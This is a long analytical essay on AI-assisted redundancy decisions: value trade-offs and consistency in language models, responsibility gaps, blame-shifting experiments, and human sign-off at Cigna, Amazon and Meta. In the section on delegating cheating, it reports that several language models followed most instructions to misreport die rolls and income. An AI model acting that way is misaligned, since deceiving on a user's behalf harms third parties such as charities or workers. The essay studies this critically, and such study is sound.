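A good reply to much of this is that the packers' example assumes someone gives the system a formula, whereas a manager using a current language model can upload the three files and ask what to do. The response may include the fact that B was on leave, a question about C's circumstances, the best case for keeping each person, and the conclusion that the decision is close. It can also quote the firm's redundancy policy or the written principles that the model's developer trained it to follow. This looks much more like a manager's deliberation than like a parcel count.

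The reply defeats the claim that AI can handle only what someone has already put on a common scale. Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models, but doubts that these models make choices at all, rather than predicting what a decision-maker would write. Wang also argues that developers settle the trade-offs between written principles during training, using a single combined measure of reward. A manager can therefore read the principles without learning how much weight each one carries.

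An experiment on hiring suggests that such trade-offs can be quite definite. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to score 10,800 invented profiles of software developers against each of 16 project descriptions. They didn't tell the model how much weight to give each characteristic, yet a simple weighted sum of the candidates' characteristics accounted for 90% of the variation in its scores. The model penalised candidates most heavily for lacking experience and for having no record on the platform. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, but the importance of other characteristics varied between groups.

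The model had been told to produce a score, and it might behave less like a formula in an open conversation. Still, the finding counts against the reply. In the packers' case, C could ask the personnel director why she chose 0.2, but nobody at the marketplace had chosen the weights that the model was in effect using.

#### How consistent they are

A language model's values would be easier to rely on if they stayed the same from case to case. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with 100 "ladders", each a set of seven statements in which one desirable feature gets steadily stronger. One ladder might go from a weak guarantee of free speech to a strong one. The researchers made models choose between each step and 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers the weak guarantee to one of the unrelated statements should also prefer the strong guarantee to that statement.

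Across 16 model versions, an average of only 59.5% of the sequences went up without a reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1%, when it could reason before answering. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%, although it made one other model less consistent. The models did worst on subjects such as religion and personal freedom. When they compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time, so the reversals did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that an earlier study by Mazeika and others overstated how coherent models' values are, and they found no sign that larger models are more coherent.

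The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the sequences did rise overall. It also forced the models to choose between statements. If Chang is right, some of those statements may have been on a par, and an arbitrary choice between them would not be a sign of incoherent values. Even so, a packer could lose a job because of an arbitrary choice that came with a confident explanation.

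The wording of a case can also change a model's moral verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as much as the verdicts varied when the models saw the same text twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. The format of the question mattered even more. The researchers tried asking for the explanation before the verdict, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt. Verdicts from these two formats and the original agreed with one another only 67.6% of the time.

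The four models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current. Newer ones may be more consistent, though four reasoning models in the same study still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. The study also looked at family quarrels rather than redundancies. But a manager could easily write "I have to let one of my team go" where the personnel department would write "The company must select one employee", and neither would expect the wording to affect who leaves. The study did not test whether people's verdicts would change as much.

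#### How easily people can steer them

A firm could respond by telling the model which values to apply, and this generally works. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,440 questions that set one value against another, such as security against independence. It compared each model's neutral answers with its answers when it had to argue for one side or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the answers moved in the expected direction for both sides. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) found that naming a value in the prompt raised the replies' score for matching that value from 0.57 to 0.83. Not every model responds equally, and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) sorts models into three groups, from weakly to strongly steerable.

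The values a model expresses in general terms are a poor guide to its choices in particular cases. When Zhang and colleagues moved from abstract statements to concrete conflicts, concern for everyone's welfare became relatively less important in eight of the ten models, while tradition and loyalty to people close at hand became more important in all ten. When time was short and the stakes were high, the models gave more priority to security and to achieving goals. A manager who describes redundancies as an emergency may therefore get a harsher list than one who doesn't, though the study did not test redundancies.

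Steerability is useful to a firm that knows what it values, but also to a manager who has already decided to dismiss C. She can ask the model to think like a finance director and then present its answer as independent advice. The instruction in the prompt now expresses the value judgement, as the weight did in the formula. The person who wrote the instruction could answer for it in the same way, if the firm keeps a copy of the prompt.

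#### Which objections remain

Chang's complaint that AI always forces a ranking is too strong for language models. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), most models put fairness and privacy ahead of performance, but Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemini Flash models expressed no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their answers. These models may have recognised a hard choice, but they could also have been uncertain or have treated the two values as equal. Wang argues that no study of models' behaviour has yet been able to tell these possibilities apart.

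If her theory is right, her point about commitment still holds, because a model's recommendation to keep the village branch doesn't commit the chain to anything. The directors have to make that commitment themselves, but they could do so by adopting the recommendation after thinking it over, so her point isn't an objection to asking a model for one.

A language model reduces Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem but doesn't remove it. It can read colleagues' praise for A's teaching, which a parcel count leaves out. But it can't take account of help that nobody wrote down, and workers who know it reads their messages have a reason to write more about the help they give.

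The objection about hidden weights gains the most force. A personnel director who tells a language model to "take hardship seriously" doesn't know whether that amounts to a weight above or below 1/3, so she doesn't know whether she is dismissing A or C. She could find out the way Hoffmann and colleagues did, by inventing hundreds of packers, varying one thing at a time and looking for the point where the recommendation changes. She would then have to decide whether that was the right point, and say why.

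## Whether responsibility weakens when a machine decides

Few personnel directors will test their software on hundreds of invented packers to find out how it weighs hardship. Most will use it without knowing, and sooner or later it will dismiss somebody for a reason that nobody at the firm foresaw. Some philosophers think nobody could then fairly be blamed. Experiments can show whether people ask machines to do things they wouldn't do themselves, and whether those who lose out still blame the person who asked, but they can't settle whether the philosophers are right.

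### Control and knowledge

The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about machines that keep learning while people use them. According to Matthias, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it, can freely decide what to do, and has suitable alternatives.

The operating manual of an ordinary machine helps the user meet these conditions. She can learn from it what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility for the results when she switches it on. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns her house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. For example, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole through no fault of her own.

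Matthias thinks learning machines make such cases much more common. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who therefore misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias calls such cases responsibility gaps, and he doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

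A depot manager who adopts a system that ranks her staff for dismissal partly fails the knowledge condition. If the system is a neural network, she can't find the reasons for its rankings by inspecting its settings and can only infer them from how it handles test cases. She may know that most of its rankings look sensible, but Matthias points out that good statistics don't rule out an error in a particular case. If the system wrongly ranks a man for dismissal after he returns from cancer treatment, he wants somebody to answer for that error.

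The manager meets the control condition much more easily. She has a fortnight, she can open any of the forty workers' files, and she can take a name off the list or refuse to use the system. Matthias says supervision is impossible when a machine, such as the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building, has more information than its operator or works too fast for the operator to follow. Speed is not an obstacle in a redundancy round. The system may have processed more information about the workers than the manager has, but she can talk to them.

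The difference shows in one of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea that an expert should check its diagnoses, because a place with an expert wouldn't need the program. The warehouse, by contrast, already employs somebody who can check.

So the manager's ignorance is mostly her own doing, or her employer's. Thompson refused to excuse public officials who should have known better, and the manager is in the same position if she had the time and the files to find out. A real gap in responsibility would need harsher conditions, such as a delivery company letting a system that learns as it goes decide every few seconds which of 5,000 drivers gets the next job. The system might gradually give one group less and less work without anybody having had reason to expect it. Even then, ignorance would be an excuse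 only until the drivers complained.

### What else can go missing

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) covers blame and three other forms of responsibility that can be lost.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | The supplier, the analyst and the manager each acted reasonably, and the harm came from the combination |
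| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their reasons to others | The manager can't tell the man why he ranked below his neighbour |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to a forum | The state owns the warehouse, and only a private supplier knows how the software works |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | The director who bought the software thinks only about the time it saves |

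Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in responsibility long before learning machines existed, though AI adds hard-to-explain software and longer chains of people. In government, for example, discretion has moved from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public rarely sees.

The gap in moral accountability matters most for redundancies, and it can exist even when there is no gap in blame, as with the manager who approves a list without opening a file. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar example, of a doctor who can't explain an AI system's diagnosis to her patient. So even if somebody is always to blame, there may be nobody who can answer for the decision in Bovens's sense.

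Active responsibility can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. A director may believe that her software's effects on people are not her concern, and then somebody has to tell her that they are. Or she may know her duty but lack the training to carry it out or the will to resist pressure from above, in which case reminding her of it would do little.

Other philosophers accept that gaps in blame exist but doubt that they matter. In the version that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Simpson and Müller point out that a bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as the technology allowed. The reply is that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. The comparison is even weaker for redundancies. A bridge collapse is obvious, but people can disagree for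 years about whether a firm dismissed the wrong packer, so an engineer couldn't say what failure rate the system has to stay below.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two possibilities. If we can trace what a machine did to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame, there is nobody we should blame, so there is still no gap.

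This argument works well for accidents. If lightning burns down a warehouse, it is a mistake to demand a culprit. The argument works less well when an AI decides to dismiss someone, because the firm chose an arrangement in which nobody could fairly be punished, so it can't treat the result as a natural event. The dismissed man is also still owed an explanation, even if nobody deserves punishment.

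Kiener (2025) goes further than Tigard and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the harm it does. That describes the warehouse better than a responsibility gap does. The supplier could have warned its customers about medical leave, the analyst could have checked the absence data, the personnel director could have run tests, and the manager could have read the file. But each of them can blame the other three, which is Bovens's problem of many hands.

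Some of the disagreement may be about what "responsibility gap" means. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control helps with the case of the depot manager, who has a good deal of control but very little knowledge.

### Tragic choices

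Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that some of them are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations or values conflict and a person has to sacrifice one to satisfy another. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients will wrong somebody whatever she does, or at least will feel that she has. In Danaher's view, a moral taint remains even if she chose as well as anyone could.

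He describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it wasn't tragic, which is comfortable but requires ignoring the truth. They can take responsibility, which develops their moral character but exposes them to guilt and to harsh blame for a problem with no clean solution. Or they can hand the choice to somebody else, who then has to bear the distress. He cites Facebook's content moderators, who decide all day what others will be spared from seeing, to show how much distress one group can end up bearing.

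As far as anyone knows, machines don't suffer distress, so handing one a tragic choice relieves a person without burdening anyone else. But the relief lasts only if nobody later traces the choice back to that person. Danaher therefore concludes that we should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open.

He adds the conditions that the choice must really be tragic, that the system must be reliable and engage with the conflicting values, and that people should discuss openly beforehand whether to delegate. He also accepts that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make such choices themselves.

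Danaher considers an objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that a person who delegates a decision keeps all of her responsibility for it. On this view, hospital managers who would be responsible for dividing a budget badly are still responsible if they let a machine divide it. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless even when making the choice oneself would have left a moral stain, as when two sides agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. He also thinks people are too quick to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

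Choosing between packers A and C looks tragic in Danaher's sense, because A has done nothing wrong and C supports a disabled parent. But his case is weaker for the warehouse than for the hospital, because the firm decided how many jobs to cut, whereas the doctor didn't cause the shortage. Some of the distress that Danaher wants to remove is also useful to C, since a manager who dreads the conversation with C has a reason to look for a vacancy at another depot first. The firm also gains from describing an ordinary cost saving as a tragedy. Danaher admits that "nefarious actors" could do this and relies on open discussion to stop them.

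Danaher's view of explanations is harder to accept. Kleinberg and his colleagues valued algorithms because investigators could inspect the trade-offs inside them. Danaher replies that for tragic choices we might sometimes prefer a system that hides its trade-offs, because spelling them out restores the burden of choosing. C would then lose her job to a system that somebody had deliberately made hard to explain.

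Danaher also discusses lotteries, which have many of the same benefits without that drawback. He thinks they suit some tragic choices but not those that need weighing. Suppose the firm concludes that it has no better reason to dismiss A than C and draws lots. Nobody has to feel that they condemned C, and the manager can still explain the decision completely: the firm could find no reason to prefer either of them, and C lost the draw. C could check that explanation, though she might hate it.

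### Blame that lands on the wrong person

When an automated system fails, sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to the system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the system and the people who designed and run it.

The main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water to part of the plant. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned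 off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed "human error". A presidential commission described the plant's systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that they had wrong information and worked in a badly designed room. The plant's managers had kept the reactor running even though they knew the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks, and they had told staff to cut corners when testing valves. She sees the same pattern in the 2018 case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, after which the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

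The depot manager could easily end up in this position. Head office chose the software, the supplier set its weights, and the personnel department gave her an afternoon to approve forty names. Her signature is on the list. If the dismissals turn out to be unlawful, the firm can say that a trained manager reviewed every one of them. A company that requires a signature in these conditions has acquired somebody to blame, whether or not it meant to. (How carefully people actually review what a system gives them is a separate matter.)

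It would be fair to blame a manager for a list she signed if she had the files, enough time and the authority to change the names. If she had none of these, blaming her would let off whoever designed the process. Elish picked well-known accidents that illustrate this second situation, so her cases can't show how often it happens. They do show that a person can take the blame for a decision while nobody who shaped it has to answer for it, so whether somebody was held responsible is a poor test of accountability.

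### How people shift blame to one another

To find out whether people escape blame more easily by delegating decisions to machines, researchers need to know how easily they escape it by delegating to other people. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) provides the usual baseline.

Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with each point worth three Swiss francs. Player A could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the two receivers. In the main version, with 144 students, A could also leave the choice to B, who had the same two options. In another version, with 132 students, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

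| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to a die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Leaving the choice to B cut A's punishment by more than two-thirds, even though A could have guaranteed a fair result. Delegating to the die reduced punishment by only about a third, from the 4.64 points lost by players who chose the unfair split themselves.

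The share of A players who delegated to B rose from 17% when receivers couldn't punish anyone to 56% when they could. Those who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 if they chose fairly and 4.73 if they chose unfairly themselves. In a version that students played ten times, receivers never learned to blame A more, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

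Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people punish each player according to how much that player raised the chance of the bad outcome. About 17% of A players chose the unfair split, 56% delegated, and 40% of the B players who then had the choice chose the unfair split. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair split was therefore about 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or 39%. Delegating raised it only to 40%, and B's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. Under their formula, these figures make A responsible for about 2% of the increase and B for the rest.

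The formula predicted punishment in the experiment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. It also implies that a firm handing redundancies to a system it knows to be harsh should get much of the blame for a harsh result, because the firm has greatly raised the chance of one. But the formula doesn't explain why receivers took a third less from players who got the unfair split by using the die than from those who chose it. It assigns no responsibility to chance, so it predicts equal blame for both.

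Companies have long paid for this kind of protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an advertisement by the McShane Group, a turnaround consultancy, for interim executives who make the unpopular decisions and then leave. Their permanent successors could then take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor".

Using a go-between can also make things worse. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how money would be divided. When a spokesperson announced an unfair division and there was room for shifting blame, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. They seem to have reacted to how the spokesperson delivered the news. If a firm sends a personnel officer to announce an AI system's decision, the worker may end up angrier with everyone involved.

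### Whether a machine gives better cover

The die result suggests that a device should protect a decision-maker less than a person does. But *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The two results may be compatible, because a die obviously can't make a mistake or judge a situation, while people may partly treat a machine as an agent that can. It would be rash to assume that all devices protect their users equally well.

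Observers also seem to judge firms less harshly when an algorithm makes the decision. Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, asked people about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. People were less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less likely to attribute the discrimination to prejudice.

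This reaction is partly justified, because deliberate discrimination is worse than unintended discrimination and an algorithm has no contempt for women. But the firm may still have neglected to test the algorithm, and the applicants lost the jobs either way. A lack of outrage can weaken accountability because informal forums, such as the press or a company's own staff, often start asking questions only when people are angry. In Bovens's terms, the company may keep its duty to explain itself while fewer people demand an explanation.

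Both experiments predate ChatGPT. People who have since used chatbots every day, and have read about employers blaming chatbots, may be more or less forgiving, so neither result measures how staff would react to an AI-assisted layoff now.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating decisions to AI might also change how managers behave, before any question of blame arises. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using 13 experiments, mostly with online samples chosen to resemble the American population.

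In the first study, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned a cent for every spot they reported, so reporting a three as a six earned three extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the groups differed only in how they instructed it:

- One group wrote rules, saying which number the program should report for each possible roll.
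- One group chose a set of examples for the program to learn from. In one set the reports were always accurate, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the third they were always six.
- One group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set a goal. A second study let 801 participants decide whether to use the program. About half did, and the pattern among them was nearly the same.

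Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicitly people have to state their instructions. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can hardly deny asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to ask for one explicitly. The comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and a dial labelled "profit" may have looked like permission. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels, and when they measured how high the reported numbers were.

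The people who set a goal in the experiment knew, or could easily have guessed, what the program would do, but they never had to put it in words. Redundancies are a close parallel. A personnel director would have to be quite brazen to write "count chemotherapy as absence" into a formula, but she could with a clear conscience tell an AI system to "protect productivity" and get the same list. This gives a firm a good reason to make directors write down weights, besides letting C ask about them.

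#### Requests in ordinary language

Most managers now instruct AI in ordinary language, so the later studies matter more. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a machine. They then paid 975 people to follow the instructions and gave the same instructions to GPT-4. They later added GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

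People said they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, which is close to the rate for written rules. They didn't ask the machine for significantly more cheating than the person. In a version about tax, where participants reported what they had earned and 35% of it went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare slightly less of their income on average (82.9%) than people (85.0%). There is therefore only weak evidence that a manager will ask a chatbot for something she wouldn't ask of a human assistant.

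The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 60% to 95%. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent instructions written for the other, so the wording didn't cause it.

Reminding the models that dishonesty violates principles of fairness made most of them only slightly more honest in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. In a firm, such a ban would be meant to restrain the manager who wants the list, but she would also be the person best placed to add it.

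All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The finding still somewhat supports the worry that ranking software removes a person who might have objected. If a director emails a personnel officer asking for a pretext to dismiss everyone over sixty, the officer may refuse, or keep a copy of the email. The experiment suggests that many people would refuse, even when refusing left them worse off. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

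#### Results that point the other way

Delegation to machines doesn't always make people behave worse, as the experiment in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* shows. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund, and all of them may lose their remaining money if the fund misses its target. Unlike in the die game, everyone gains if the group cooperates. The article also reports earlier evidence for the pessimistic view, including a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human.

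So the effect probably depends on what the user stands to gain. An AI agent that carries out plans faithfully can help people keep to a generous plan as well as a selfish one. If a firm set a fair redundancy policy before knowing whom the policy would affect, software might follow it better than managers whose friends were at risk. But a firm that wanted a particular result could also use software to get it.

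After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of those who wrote instructions in the studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. However, the task took only a few minutes and was very different from telling forty people that they have lost their jobs.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

None of these experiments involved an executive making a decision about a company. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the ten die rolls. An executive may stand to gain a bonus, but she also has a reputation to protect, a legal department and colleagues who will remember what she did, so it's unclear whether she would cheat more or less than an online participant. Köbis and colleagues point out that the die-roll task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive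 selling, which is a reason to take it seriously. But neither behaviour requires a manager to weigh loyalty against output.

The die game also has a correct answer, and everyone knows that reporting a three as a six is a lie. When a personnel director gives hardship a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, there is no true weight that she has misreported. Vague instructions may make self-deception easier in such cases, since there is no die roll to check the result against. But they may also be honest, because she doesn't know how much hardship ought to count. The experiments can't distinguish self-deception from this honest uncertainty.

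Results about blame also apply poorly to workplaces because the receivers in Zurich knew exactly who had delegated and what the alternatives were. A dismissed worker often doesn't know that software was involved, let alone who chose it. Such workers might blame whoever signed the letter, which would produce more crumple zones than the experiment suggests, or they might blame "the company" and no one in particular.

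A field study could test several of these points by extending the trial that gives ranking software to only some depots. The employer would divide its depots at random into three groups, all under one written redundancy policy that protects people on medical leave. Managers in the first group would choose whom to make redundant themselves. Those in the second would write explicit rules for a ranking system, and those in the third would give the same system a general goal. Every manager would have the same amount of time and full authority to change the list, and an independent panel would check each name against the policy before the employer sent any redundancy letters.

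If managers who set a goal produced more policy-breaking lists than managers who wrote rules, the effect Köbis and colleagues found would extend to real managers. If managers without software broke the policy just as often, the software would have made no difference.

Researchers would measure blame by asking the workers on the final lists whom they held responsible, then comparing the answers with the panel's view of who had controlled the outcome. There would be a responsibility gap wherever the panel could find nobody with enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. If the panel traced the fault to head office and the workers blamed the depot manager, that would be a moral crumple zone. If the panel found five people at fault where the workers could name none, Kiener would be right about responsibility, but the workers would still lack an explanation.

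## Whether human sign-off keeps judgement in the decision

Companies accused of letting software make a decision often reply that people made it, or could have stopped it. Amazon and Meta have both given versions of this answer, and doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off on every denial that software prepared. How much human judgement a sign-off adds depends on what the person did before giving it.

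### Cigna's doctors

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a program to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved procedures. If the procedure was not on the list, the program sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. One doctor denied more than 60,000 claims in a month.

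Signing off 60,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 20 hours. In that time, the warehouse manager could spend half an hour on each of her forty redundancies.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program checked the billing codes of common, inexpensive procedures so that it could pay doctors faster, and that because the review came after treatment, nobody went without care. That answers a charge of withholding treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. The response also doesn't explain what the doctors' approval added.

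Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and the company replied that it could not confirm that the program had handled their claims. In 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked.

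Cigna's doctors had the training to judge claims and access to patients' files, but at the speed ProPublica reported, they could not have used either.

### Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a worker the company had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". The Verge published the letter in April 2019. Amazon then said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, and added that supervisors could override the system.

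SmarterArticles' blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which retells the case, adds that Amazon dismissed about 300 of roughly 2,500 full-time workers there for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Among other things, the system recorded "time off task", the minutes a worker's scanner sat idle. In 2021 Amazon began averaging this measure over a longer period, but did not drop it.

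The lawyer's letter and the company's denial can both be accurate. If the system starts a dismissal and a supervisor may stop it, the supervisor has given no input unless she steps in. How often supervisors step in matters a great deal, and the total of 300 dismissals in Baltimore doesn't show how often they did. If they had stopped another 200, they would have been exercising judgement, but if they had stopped only three, their power to override would have been mostly a formality.

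A company also has reasons to describe the same system differently to different audiences. It benefits from stressing automation when a worker complains that a supervisor treated him unfairly, and human supervision when journalists write that robots are firing people.

### The layoffs at Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the people it had chosen to lay off sued anonymously. According to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), all of them had taken protected leave and had asked for or received an adjustment for a disability. About half had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or a relative who needed care.

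The plaintiffs allege that Meta used several AI systems to score, rank and select staff for layoffs. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists an assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, productivity scores based on keystrokes and browser history, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. Meta allegedly left these systems running while people were on leave, which lowered those people's scores. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the complaint's central charge, that Meta did not choose whom to lay off through the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

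Meta denies it. Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department, told the court in a declaration that business leaders had chosen whom to dismiss by neutral written criteria: job level, past performance ratings, length of service, location, function, specialist skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She said that AI had not selected anyone and that nobody had lost a job because of leave or disability. Meta also denies that it considered employees' use of AI when selecting people for dismissal or reviewing their performance.

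Each side could be partly right. Past performance ratings are among Meta's criteria, and the employees say that AI tools assisted its performance reviews. A business leader could have made every selection herself and still have relied on a rating that was lower because someone had taken leave. Nobody has yet shown that this happened. One of the 26 says his manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected, and if that is true, a person was penalising leave, whatever the software did.

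On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs while the claims went to arbitration, a private process the employees had agreed to when they joined Meta. He made no finding about how Meta had chosen whom to lay off. He wrote that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened", and because they had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, he had to accept it. But he thought they had raised "serious questions", and said the credibility of Meta's witnesses would have to be tested through the exchange of evidence in arbitration, as Black (2026) reports in *'Wave of the Future'*.

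Orrick also held that money could later make up for most of what the employees stood to lose, including health insurance and shares, but he treated immigration status differently. Four of the employees had visas that Meta sponsored, and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Orrick ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four, but not the other 22.

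Meta then opposed a longer-lasting order, saying it would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get the order, because the record did not persuade him that they would probably win. He pointed them back to arbitration, where they can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs, as Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*.

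The claim that AI chose any of the 26 is still an allegation, and the public may never learn whether it is true, because arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers in other cases, told Wiessner in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is…* that someone who proved in arbitration that a system was discriminatory would have no way to share that with other employees. An arbitrator is a forum in Bovens's sense only for the people who bring a claim.

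### Rubber-stamping as a way round the rules

In 2019, Ben Wagner, then a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called rubber-stamping "quasi-automation", in which a system makes the decision and a person is there only to approve it. His examples were self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and social media moderation.

Wagner's main concern was that laws written for fully automated decisions stop applying once a person approves the result, even if she changes nothing. A company can therefore avoid these laws by hiring someone to click "approve", a loophole that California's new corroboration rule is meant to narrow. If something goes wrong, that person may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision she had little control over.

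Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably. He also argued that such policies do harm, because an official who doubts a risk score may still accept it if a person will check it, and the people who bought the score can later blame that person.

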